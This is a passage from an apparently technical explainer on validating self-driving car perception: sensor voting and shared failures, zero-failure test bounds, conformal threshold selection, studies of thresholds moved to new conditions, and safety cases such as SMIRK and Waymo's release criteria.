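With weighting, the invented detector appears to meet both criteria at a threshold of 0.5. If 7% of its 1,000 false detections are critical, 70 remain, which is within the limit of 100. That share is the most favourable in the range Kaul and colleagues report. If 35% of its 20 misses are critical, 7 remain, which seems better than the person's 10.

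But the person's misses need the same weighting. If 35% of them are critical too, the person has 3.5 critical misses and the detector has twice as many. The detector could pass only if its misses were less dangerous than the person's, and the experiments on human miss rates described earlier didn't measure how dangerous the misses were. The detector still fails the confidence rule, because half the accepted detections are wrong, whether or not those errors matter.

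A developer could replace the confidence rule with one that applies only to detections in the car's path. The new rule may well be better, but it needs its own justification. A reviewer has good reason to be suspicious if the developer adopts it only after the detector has failed the original rule.

The software also can't use these measures to choose which detections to ignore while the car is driving, because they require a list of the real objects, which exists only for labelled recordings. On the road, the software has to use the same possibly wrong detections to judge whether an object is in the car's path, as it did in Tempe.

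### Adding independent sensors

Additional sensors can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time, which moving the threshold can't do. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real objects and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases where nothing is there, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

If the car reacts when either of two sensors reports an object, it misses only the objects that both miss, or 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. But it reacts to the false alarms of both, which is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. If it reacts only when both sensors agree, the two figures swap places. With three sensors and a rule that at least two must agree, the result is wrong only when two or three sensors are wrong together:

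3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%

This applies to misses and false alarms alike, so both are more than 30 times rarer than with one sensor.

The sensors can also have a shared failure, in which a common cause makes them all wrong at the same time. Heavy spray, for example, might hide a real car from all of them or produce the same phantom in all of them. If this happens in 0.5% of cases, the total error is 0.5% plus 99.5% of the independent error.

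| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Misses with shared failure | False alarms with shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.51% | 2.48% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 2.48% | 0.51% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.53% | 0.53% |

With the shared failure, two-of-three voting is only about three times as good as a single sensor. The shared failure accounts for 94% of the remaining errors, so adding a fourth or fifth sensor with the same weakness would hardly help.

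Voting could also help the invented detector meet the criteria. Three independent detectors with the same error rates, each at a threshold of 0.5, would together miss about one real object and make about three false detections. The combination would meet all three criteria, although each detector alone meets none at that threshold. But if a tenth of each detector's errors were common to all three, the combination would miss about three objects and make about 102 false detections, just over the limit of 100.

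### Mobileye's argument for redundancy

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, used similar reasoning in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The paper distinguishes a safety-critical miss, where the system treats a dangerous situation as safe, from a safety-critical "ghost", where it treats a safe situation as dangerous. It considers how to keep such mistakes below one per billion hours. Checking that rate directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, which the paper compares to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

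The paper instead proposes combining three subsystems and following the majority. If each subsystem independently makes a mistake in a fraction p of hours, at least two will make a mistake in the same hour about 3p² of the time. To keep this below 10^−9, p has to be below about 1.8 × 10^−5, or one mistake in 55,000 hours. By the formula used earlier for validation targets, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 160,000 hours without a mistake for each subsystem. Testing the whole system directly would take 3 billion hours.

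The saving depends on the subsystems making mistakes independently. The paper argues that approximate independence is "likely to hold" once misses and ghosts are considered separately. But if even 1% of a subsystem's mistakes had a cause that also affected another subsystem, these shared mistakes alone would be 180 times as frequent as the target allows. To meet the target, they would have to make up fewer than about one in 18,000 of each subsystem's mistakes.

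Testing the subsystems separately can't show that they rarely make the same mistake at the same time, because shared mistakes appear only when the subsystems run side by side. Test driving would take 3 billion hours to show that these mistakes occur less than once in a billion hours. The developer therefore has to argue from the design that the subsystems share no important weakness, for instance because they use different kinds of sensor and different software.

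A less extreme target makes the argument easier. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) aims for one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours, using independent subsystems that each fail about once in 10,000 hours. Two such subsystems would fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, so the system can still meet the target if less than about one in 1,100 of each subsystem's failures are shared.

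The paper calls a direct test of this target infeasible because it would take 30 billion miles. But 10 million hours at its assumed 30 mph is 300 million miles, not much more than Waymo's 271 million. Software updates are the practical obstacle, because the paper would restart the count after each one, and Waymo's total covers many versions.

### How sensors fail together

A system can fail even when all its sensors work, because they feed the same software. In Tempe, radar and lidar detected the woman more than three seconds before she became visible in the camera recordings, so using different kinds of sensor did help, and the system reported no sensor fault. But all the sensors fed the same tracking and prediction software, as any additional sensor would have, and that software discarded her history each time her classification changed.

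The Volvo's own emergency braking was closer to an independent channel because it had its own software and could brake without Uber's software. But the two channels were not fully separate, because their radars could interfere with each other and they used the same brakes. Uber stopped the interference by changing its radar frequency, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority over the brakes.

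*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes using a different method in each channel. One channel combines several trained models by voting, and a fallback channel uses fixed rules whose behaviour engineers can predict and verify. This protects against weaknesses that come from training, such as an object missing from every model's training data, but it protects less well against causes outside the software, such as mud on the lens of a camera that both channels depend on.

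A parked van is another shared cause, since it can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car. Roadside sensors can detect the pedestrian from a different angle. At an intersection in Germany, Liao and colleagues found that adding roadside lidar to the car's own raised average precision for objects relevant to the car from 57% to 67%. On a stricter test that penalised placing objects too far away, average precision rose only from 55% to 56%. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car. With cameras and lidar together, most of the gain remained, with average precision rising from 61% to 68%.

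Combining sensors inside one trained model also doesn't guarantee the benefits of voting. In Kaul and colleagues' results, BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, produced 91% fewer phantom cars than the lidar-only CenterPoint but missed 9% more real ones. At that threshold, it behaved more like a rule requiring two sensors to agree than like two-of-three voting.

### When the channels disagree

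*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends majority voting because it reduces both missed objects and unnecessary emergency stops. But the paper points out that a developer can't use redundancy to justify poorly developed channels. Under ISO 26262, the developer may lower a channel's Automotive Safety Integrity Level only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. A perception channel that relies on the others to correct its errors doesn't meet this condition, so it must still be developed to the original level.

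Voting also raises the problem of what the car should do when the channels disagree. Two independent sensors that are each wrong 1% of the time disagree in 1.98% of cases. A car that compared them once every second and stopped at every disagreement would stop about 71 times an hour. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes this loss of availability as the main drawback of designs that resemble majority voting. Perception channels differ in many small, harmless ways, and any of these differences can trigger the fallback and stop the car.

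The paper describes an alternative in which the car drives only through space that both channels report as free. When the channels disagree, the car can often steer around the disputed area or slow down instead of stopping. For obstacles, however, this is the either-of-two rule, under which anything that either channel reports blocks the path. That includes real objects that the other channel missed, but also every phantom.

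## Testing whether an error limit holds

An error limit, whether for one sensor or for several combined by voting, is only useful if a test can show that the system stays within it. A stricter limit requires more test data, even if the system makes no errors.

### How many clean trials a limit requires

Suppose a developer accepts an error rate of at most α, for example a miss rate of 1% per stop sign. A model with exactly this error rate detects one sign with probability 1 − α, and n independent signs in a row with probability (1 − α)^n. If such a model should have at most a small chance δ of passing the test, then (1 − α)^n has to be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure bound:

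n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − α)

When the limit α is small, ln(1 − α) is close to −α. With a δ of 5%, ln δ is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/α. This is the earlier formula for test distances, applied to separate trials.

| Error limit | Clean trials for δ = 5% | Clean trials for δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Testing an error limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many trials, but cutting the chance of a wrong conclusion from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more.

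The last row is the invented target for missed stop signs. A car that encounters a stop sign every two miles would have to drive about 600,000 miles to encounter 300,000, and someone would have to check that it detected each one in time. If it missed one, the number of signs needed would rise to about 474,000.

A model that meets the limit can easily fail this test. Over 3/α trials, a model with half the permitted error rate makes 1.5 errors on average and has only a 22% chance of making none. Even a model with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about one time in four. The developer therefore needs either a model with an error rate far below the limit or a longer test that allows a few errors.

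### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same bound to whole cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

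The table shows their results for three questions, using the human rates for deaths, reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and reported crashes (190).

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
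| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is much larger because precision depends on the number of deaths observed. With x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to observe that many. The third row is for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

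Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the resulting 400 years "just silly" because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months. He is right that the number of years depends on the size of the fleet, and Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles. But a fleet of 100,000 cars would already be in public use, so this evidence would come too late to inform the decision to release them.

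### Very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the reliability people demand of critical software is often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. In the exchange that Jones posted, Strigini gives their example of commercial aviation, where the limit is 10^−9 accidents per hour. As with Mobileye's target, testing this limit would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Strigini says the hours an aircraft flies before certification add almost nothing to what people could already claim about it.

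If someone initially considers every failure rate equally likely and then observes t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 10,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of getting through the next 10,000 without one, but about a 1% chance of getting through the next million.

These calculations assume that neither the system nor its surroundings change. Strigini concedes this is normally false, but considers them useful because a claim that fails under the best conditions will also fail under real ones.

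One response is to count what the developer knew before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) do this with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states how confident they are that the car already meets an ambitious goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumption that fits this belief. For a test without deaths, the assumption is that a car that misses the goal has a death rate just above the limit, where it is hardest to detect.

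An assessor who is 90% confident before the test that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, means improving those odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is only 10% confident starts with odds of 1 to 9 and must improve them by a factor of 171. That takes 476 million miles without a death, considerably more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

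Most of the evidence in the favourable case comes from the initial 90%, so the developer has to justify that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, if engineers can verify the subsystem by conventional methods. This argument is harder to make for perception, which has to recognise the danger before the subsystem can respond.

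Prior evidence is also hard to transfer between cities. Suppose the car has driven those 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to make the same claim about another. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car must drive another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million, more than the first city required.

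Another response is to count near misses, which are more common than deaths. If there were 1,000 near misses for every death, 275,000 miles without a near miss would be enough. But this requires knowing the ratio for the automated car, and a ratio from human drivers may not apply. A car that brakes early for everyone it detects but occasionally fails to detect someone could have few near misses for each death. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims based on a similar shortcut, which is to extrapolate the falling rate at which test drivers have to take over.

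Simulation can focus on rare dangers. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs once every 100,000 miles and the limit is one crash from a cut-in every 100 million miles. The car can then crash in at most one of every 1,000 cut-ins, and 3,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash would show that it meets this limit. Encountering that many on the road would take 300 million miles. However, the result depends on how often cut-ins really happen, whether the simulated ones are typical, and whether the simulated sensors fail as real ones do. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) finds that neither scenario nor mileage testing is always better, and calls for formal reasoning about how well simulated results match real ones.

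### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The zero-failure bound applies to a finished system, but the developer first has to choose a confidence threshold. Trying 100 thresholds on one set of recordings and keeping the best makes the result look better than it is, because some thresholds do well by luck. Conformal risk control and Learn then Test account for this, and both use labelled calibration data that the developer kept out of training.

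Conformal risk control works for errors that can only decrease as the threshold moves in one direction. Misses are an example, since lowering the confidence threshold never removes a correct detection. To limit the average share of pedestrians missed per image, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on n calibration images and record the share of pedestrians it misses in each image at each threshold.
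2. Add one imaginary image in which it misses everyone.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which the average over all n + 1 images is within the limit.

The imaginary image represents the next image from the road, and the method counts everything in it as missed. Suppose the limit is 10% and there are 999 calibration images. If the detector misses an average of 10.5% at a threshold of 0.4 and 9.2% at 0.3, including the imaginary image raises these averages to 10.6% and 9.3%, so the developer chooses 0.3.

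This guarantees a miss rate of at most 10% on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. An unlucky set can still produce a threshold with a higher miss rate.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for choosing a threshold with at most a δ chance that its true error rate is above the limit. The method works even if errors don't consistently rise or fall as the threshold changes. In the version that suits a detector, the developer lists the candidate thresholds in advance and tests them in order, starting with the strictest. For each one, the developer calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. A candidate passes if its p-value is at most δ. The developer stops at the first failure and uses the last candidate that passed.

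The table shows an invented example with 1,000 independent frames. The limit allows false detections in at most 1% of frames, and δ is 5%.

| Confidence threshold | Frames with a false detection | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.004% | Pass |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.3% | Pass |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2.9% | Pass, chosen |
| 0.6 | 7 | 22% | Fail, stop |

At a threshold of 0.6, the measured rate of 0.7% is below the limit, but a detector with a true rate of 1% would do this well more than one time in five. The fixed order makes the guarantee possible because the developer can end up with a bad threshold only by accepting the first bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ, however many candidates follow. A candidate with no errors has a p-value of (1 − α)^n, so the zero-failure bound also gives the minimum amount of data this method needs.

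*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that such guarantees hold no matter how good the model is. A poor detector can therefore have a valid guarantee, but may have to discard most of its detections to get one.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues applied conformal prediction and conformal risk control to railway signals in 2023. Conformal prediction can be used to enlarge detected boxes until they reliably contain the object. With 99 calibration signals, the developer measures how many pixels each detected box would have to grow to contain its signal, and takes the 90th smallest result. If the detector enlarges every new box by that amount, the box contains the signal at least 90% of the time. This helps only with signals that the detector finds, because a missed signal has no box to enlarge.

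Patel and Jung note that earlier work on this kind of camera detection took its calibration and test data from the same dataset. This fits the assumption behind both methods that new data come from the same source as the calibration data, with the same mix of weather, distances and places. The assumption no longer holds when a car drives out of sunshine into rain.

### Moving a threshold to new conditions

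Patel and Jung tested how a threshold performs outside the conditions it was chosen for. They trained four copies of a lidar detector on KITTI and four on nuScenes, each from a different random starting point, and considered only cars. A detection counted only if at least three of the four copies found the same car. They measured its uncertainty in two ways, by how much the copies disagreed about the box and by how low their average confidence was. They then discarded detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

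The researchers used Learn then Test to choose thresholds that kept the share of wrong detections, averaged over frames, within a limit. They then applied each threshold unchanged in another condition. They moved thresholds in both directions between near and far objects on each dataset, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two datasets. The move between datasets also changed the detector, so it served as a control and doesn't represent one car arriving in a new country.

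For each move, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the new condition. The performance target was "applicable" if the whole interval was within the limit and "not applicable" if the whole interval was above it. Otherwise the result was "not determined", even though the detector may be exceeding the limit.

Testing every combination of eight moves, two measures of uncertainty, three error limits and five random divisions of the data gave 240 outcomes. The 1% limit was one of the actual targets, and the 5% and 10% limits were exploratory. There was too little data to choose any threshold for the stricter targets of 0.1% and 0.01%.

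When Patel and Jung counted every frame as an independent trial, 168 of the 240 outcomes were either "applicable" or "not applicable". At the 1% limit, only moving the box-disagreement threshold from nuScenes to KITTI failed on all five splits of the data. Two moves between near and far failed on some splits, and no change of weather failed. At 10%, moves from near to far and from clear weather to rain failed on at least four of the five splits for at least one measure of uncertainty. Moves from far to near and from rain to clear weather always passed.

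Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a move to a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the new condition itself typically kept no more than 33%, so the move wasn't the main reason for the loss. On nuScenes, the detector had found only 40% of the labelled cars before the filter discarded anything. If 29% of those detections remained, the planning software would receive about 12% of the cars.

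One threshold moved from KITTI to nuScenes met the limit by discarding almost every detection.

### A score that missed the change

Developers often judge a measure of uncertainty by how well it separates correct detections from wrong ones. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows this score for four moves that exceeded a limit.

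| Move | Separation score | Share of detections that were wrong before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

The score fell with distance. In rain, however, it rose slightly, even though the share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%.

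The separation score doesn't show whether wrong detections have become more common. Suppose a filter accepts 60% of correct detections and 15% of wrong ones in any weather, so it separates them equally well. If 33% of detections are wrong before filtering, 11% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 42% are wrong before filtering, 15% of the accepted ones are wrong. In rain, the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames. One wrong detection is half of the accepted detections in a frame with two, but a tenth in a frame with ten, so the average share of wrong detections per frame can rise faster than the share across all frames combined.

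The scale of the measurements differed between the datasets. The copies trained on KITTI agreed more closely with each other, so a threshold suited to nuScenes was too lenient for KITTI. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes, even though the separation score was much higher on KITTI.

So a developer who monitored only this score would have noticed the problem with distance but missed the other two. The causes are less certain than the numbers. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, and some of the "wrong" detections on KITTI may be real cars that nobody labelled.

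### Counting recordings instead of frames

The 168 decided outcomes depend on frames being independent, which is as unrealistic here as in the stop-sign example. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds and has two labelled frames a second.

A standard formula for grouped data shows how much this matters. If each recording has m frames and the errors in any two of its frames have a correlation of ρ, the recording is worth about

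m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With 40 frames and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The 6,019 validation frames of nuScenes would then provide as much evidence as roughly 300 independent ones. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

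Nobody has measured the correlation for these detectors, so Patel and Jung repeated their analysis with each whole recording as one trial. This analysis decided only 5 of the 240 outcomes, all on nuScenes, and in each the threshold met the 10% limit. The data did not show, for any threshold, whether it met the 1% limit after a move.

The zero-failure bound gives the minimum number of recordings needed to support an error limit. At a 1% limit and a δ of 5%, choosing a threshold takes at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 299 accepted recordings, none with a wrong detection. Testing the threshold in a new condition takes ln(0.025)/ln(0.99), or 368, because the confidence interval is two-sided and each side gets half of the 5%. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, and KITTI's has 45 drives. After Patel and Jung divided the scenes, each step had at most 12 rainy ones. Even if all 12 recordings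 had no wrong detections, they couldn't show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 22%.

The two steps together need 667 separate recordings. At 20 seconds each, that is less than four hours of driving, but the recordings have to come from different occasions. Even separate nuScenes scenes can share a car, a day and the weather if they come from one longer drive. A carmaker with a test fleet could collect 667 suitable recordings in ordinary rain, but a limit of 0.1% would require ten times as many.

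These results come from one type of detector, which Patel and Jung trained on nuScenes for about half the usual time. A production system might keep far more of its correct detections, but proving that it met the limit would take just as many recordings.

### Planning the test

A developer can calculate how many recordings are needed before collecting any. The count should be of drives made on separate occasions, not frames, because 300 clips cut from one long drive are not 300 independent trials.

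Each driving condition needs its own test. If 90% of the driving is in clear weather with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% is in rain with a rate of 5%, the overall rate is 0.95%. A detector could therefore meet a 1% limit in a test on this mix even though its error rate in rain is five times the limit. A detector that meets the limit separately in clear weather and in rain also meets it for any mix of the two, provided that the test recordings for each condition resemble actual driving in that condition.

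Relying on several tests at once raises the chance that at least one verdict is wrong, so Patel and Jung divide δ by the number of tests. For ten conditions at a 1% limit, this increases the minimum for each test from 368 recordings to 597, for a total of almost 6,000.

The developer must also report how many correct detections the filter discarded and must set a second limit, on missed objects. Patel and Jung recommend testing this limit in the same conditions and with the same method as the first.

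Test records also have to distinguish misses from false detections. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if the log records only that the software failed, even when they try to interpret it cautiously. The type of error can be difficult to record on the road. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a collision, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

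A large test set can still have the same gaps as the training data. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, 2019) examined a pedestrian detector and found internal features that depended on seeing the lower half of the body. These features were active in more than 80% of cases when the legs were visible and in at most 25% when the researchers masked the legs. A test set with few pedestrians standing behind parked cars would give an acceptable average without revealing this weakness.

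*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) therefore proposes searching for images that are likely to make the model fail. As with the difficult images that Hawkins added, the developer still needs a separate, representative set to estimate the error rate.

Test results also apply only to the software version that produced them, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes. Perception tests are easier to repeat than road mileage tests, because a developer can run a new model on old recordings. But if engineers adjust the model after seeing its errors on those recordings, it will do better on them than on new ones, so the developer needs new recordings for the final test.

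If a threshold doesn't keep errors within the limit in rain, the developer can exclude rain from the operational design domain or, if the car can reliably recognise rain, choose a stricter threshold for it. If the result is "not determined", Patel and Jung advise collecting more independent recordings and treating the condition as unverified in the meantime.

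## Approving a release

Different teams test the software to answer different questions. After the tests, the developer uses a safety case to connect their results to the claim that the car is acceptably safe. A person or committee then has to decide whether to accept that claim and allow the software on public roads.

### Building the argument in six stages

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a trained model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the same stop-sign detector as the BSI example. The safety argument is a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and a piece of evidence, such as a test report, at the end of each branch. AMLAS has six stages, each with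 a template for the developer to fill in.

1. Scoping: The developer describes what the model does in the car and where the car will drive, and identifies the vehicle's safety requirements that the model has to meet.
2. Requirements: The developer turns these into limits on the model's errors and a list of conditions, such as rain and glare, in which the limits must hold. To check the limits, experts can review them or simulate a car whose model obeys them.
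3. Data: The images have to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. In the example they come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so someone has to remove German signs that UK drivers never see. The developer trains the model on one set of images, compares candidate models on another and keeps a third for verification.
4. Learning: The developer trains many candidates and records the reason for each design choice. If several candidates meet the limits, the developer picks one with a good balance between misses and false detections.
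5. Verification: People who did not develop the model test it on the third set, which deliberately contains many difficult cases. Mathematical proofs can sometimes show that small changes to an image won't change the model's answer, but they don't yet work for many networks of industrial size.
6. Deployment: Engineers install the model on the car's own computer and repeat the tests, because that computer may need a compressed version that makes more errors. They also record their assumptions about the sensors and surroundings, and plan how to notice when one no longer holds.

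A failure at any stage can send the developer back to an earlier one. If the model fails in fog, for instance, the developer may have to collect more foggy images.

This structure makes gaps easier to find, but it doesn't set the numerical limits a model must meet. The first template assumes that someone has already identified the right safety requirements for the vehicle. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to define precise metrics for a model's safety requirements. A developer could therefore complete all six stages with limits that are far too lax.

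### SMIRK, a published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish a full safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the trained model in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components, which required 34 documents and data sets even for this small system.

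When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the detector reports one, a filter checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The filter is a network that compresses the picture and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar objects well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. The car brakes only if the object passes the filter and a final plausibility check.

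Rejecting unfamiliar objects in this way makes the car less cautious about them. Borg and colleagues could justify this because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses. They judged that the driver could not counteract false braking, so they allowed the system to miss up to 7% of nearby pedestrians but to produce only one false detection per 1,000 images.

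The table compares four of the limits with the results on the verification data, which include 158,066 images at distances of up to 80 m.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
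| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also met its limits on position error and processing time. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm (the limit was 50 cm), and it took at most 52 milliseconds to process an image (the limit was 100 milliseconds).

Neither version meets all four limits in the table. The detector alone produces too many false detections. The filter fixes that, but leaves 2.3% of sequences with repeated misses, which is too many. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter passes because their results table uses a limit of 3%. But under their written requirement, 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss, so the limit should be 1%.

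The detector's confidence threshold was set at 0.448 to keep false detections on the development images to 0.1%. The rate was twice as high on the verification images, which showed people and shapes that the detector had not encountered. As in Patel and Jung's tests, a threshold that met a limit on one set of data didn't meet it on another.

### What the filter discarded

The filter removed 307 of the 330 false detections within 80 m. It also removed 2,762 correct detections, about nine for every false one it removed. All of the lost correct detections were of pedestrians less than 50 m away, where a miss is most dangerous.

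The verification images contained three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. The filter discarded 13 correct detections of the woman, 203 of the child and 2,546 of the worker. None of the three appeared in the training data. The people in that data wore ordinary clothes, so the worker's clothes may have differed most from theirs.

By these counts, SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8% of the images in which he was within 50 m. The average of 3.2% is well within the 7% limit, but the worker's rate exceeds it, and another requirement is that SMIRK detect pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for the child, whom they considered the hardest case, and found that SMIRK met them. The same check for the worker would have shown that SMIRK missed him too often.

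The misses also came in clusters. There were only 2,972 misses in total, but 3,499 five-frame sequences contained more than one, which is possible only if many misses were close together. One likely reason is that SMIRK keeps rejecting an object once its filter has rejected it, regardless of later frames.

Most of the remaining false detections were of distant children, whose detected boxes overlapped too little with the true ones to count as correct. Borg and colleagues point out that braking for these children would be right. A limit on false detections in images can therefore penalise correct braking.

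### Where the limits came from and where they apply

Borg and colleagues took the 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed by testing that SMIRK could achieve it. That shows the limit is feasible but not that it is safe. Their safety case doesn't derive the limit from an acceptable rate of collisions, a gap that Salay and colleagues also found in earlier safety cases.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 m or 20 m from the car. SMIRK slowed the car from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before one impact, but the car was travelling at 16 m/s in the other and hardly slowed before it hit the pedestrian.

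To test SMIRK on unfamiliar inputs, Borg and colleagues moved simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, into the car's path. SMIRK didn't brake in any of the 13 scenarios or in the 13 versions with slightly varied speeds and distances. Even if all 26 runs were independent, SMIRK could still brake falsely in up to 11% of such encounters, by the zero-failure bound. The shapes are also a weak test of how the filter would treat a deer or a fallen branch. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator contains only what someone has added, which severely limits the variety of objects.

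SMIRK's developers kept the task manageable by restricting the operational design domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. During development, they switched off the filter for objects within 10 m because it couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

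Limiting a car to a narrow domain isn't enough if the developers didn't build its software to meet safety requirements. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) assessed version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, for use on a 3.4 km stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. The researchers analysed the hazards of driving there, derived safety goals and requirements from them, and found that Apollo did not meet most of the requirements specific to machine learning. A safety case for using Apollo on that road would therefore lack much of the evidence it needs, although the assessment doesn't show how often the software would overlook a car there.

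### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's software already drives on public roads, and the company has to approve each new release. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, describe the company's twelve approval criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* and offer them as a model for the industry.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above a risk target |
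| Cybersecurity | How likely and how harmful an attack would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the system handles conflicts started by others, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, strandings and slowings |
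| Rules of the road | How often the car complies with traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
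| Field safety | Whether staff detect and respond to new dangers in service |

None of the twelve criteria sets a limit on misses, false detections or confidence scores. They cover perception indirectly. The system safety criterion covers hazards caused by individual components, and verification covers the requirements engineers have written for those components, which could include a maximum miss rate.

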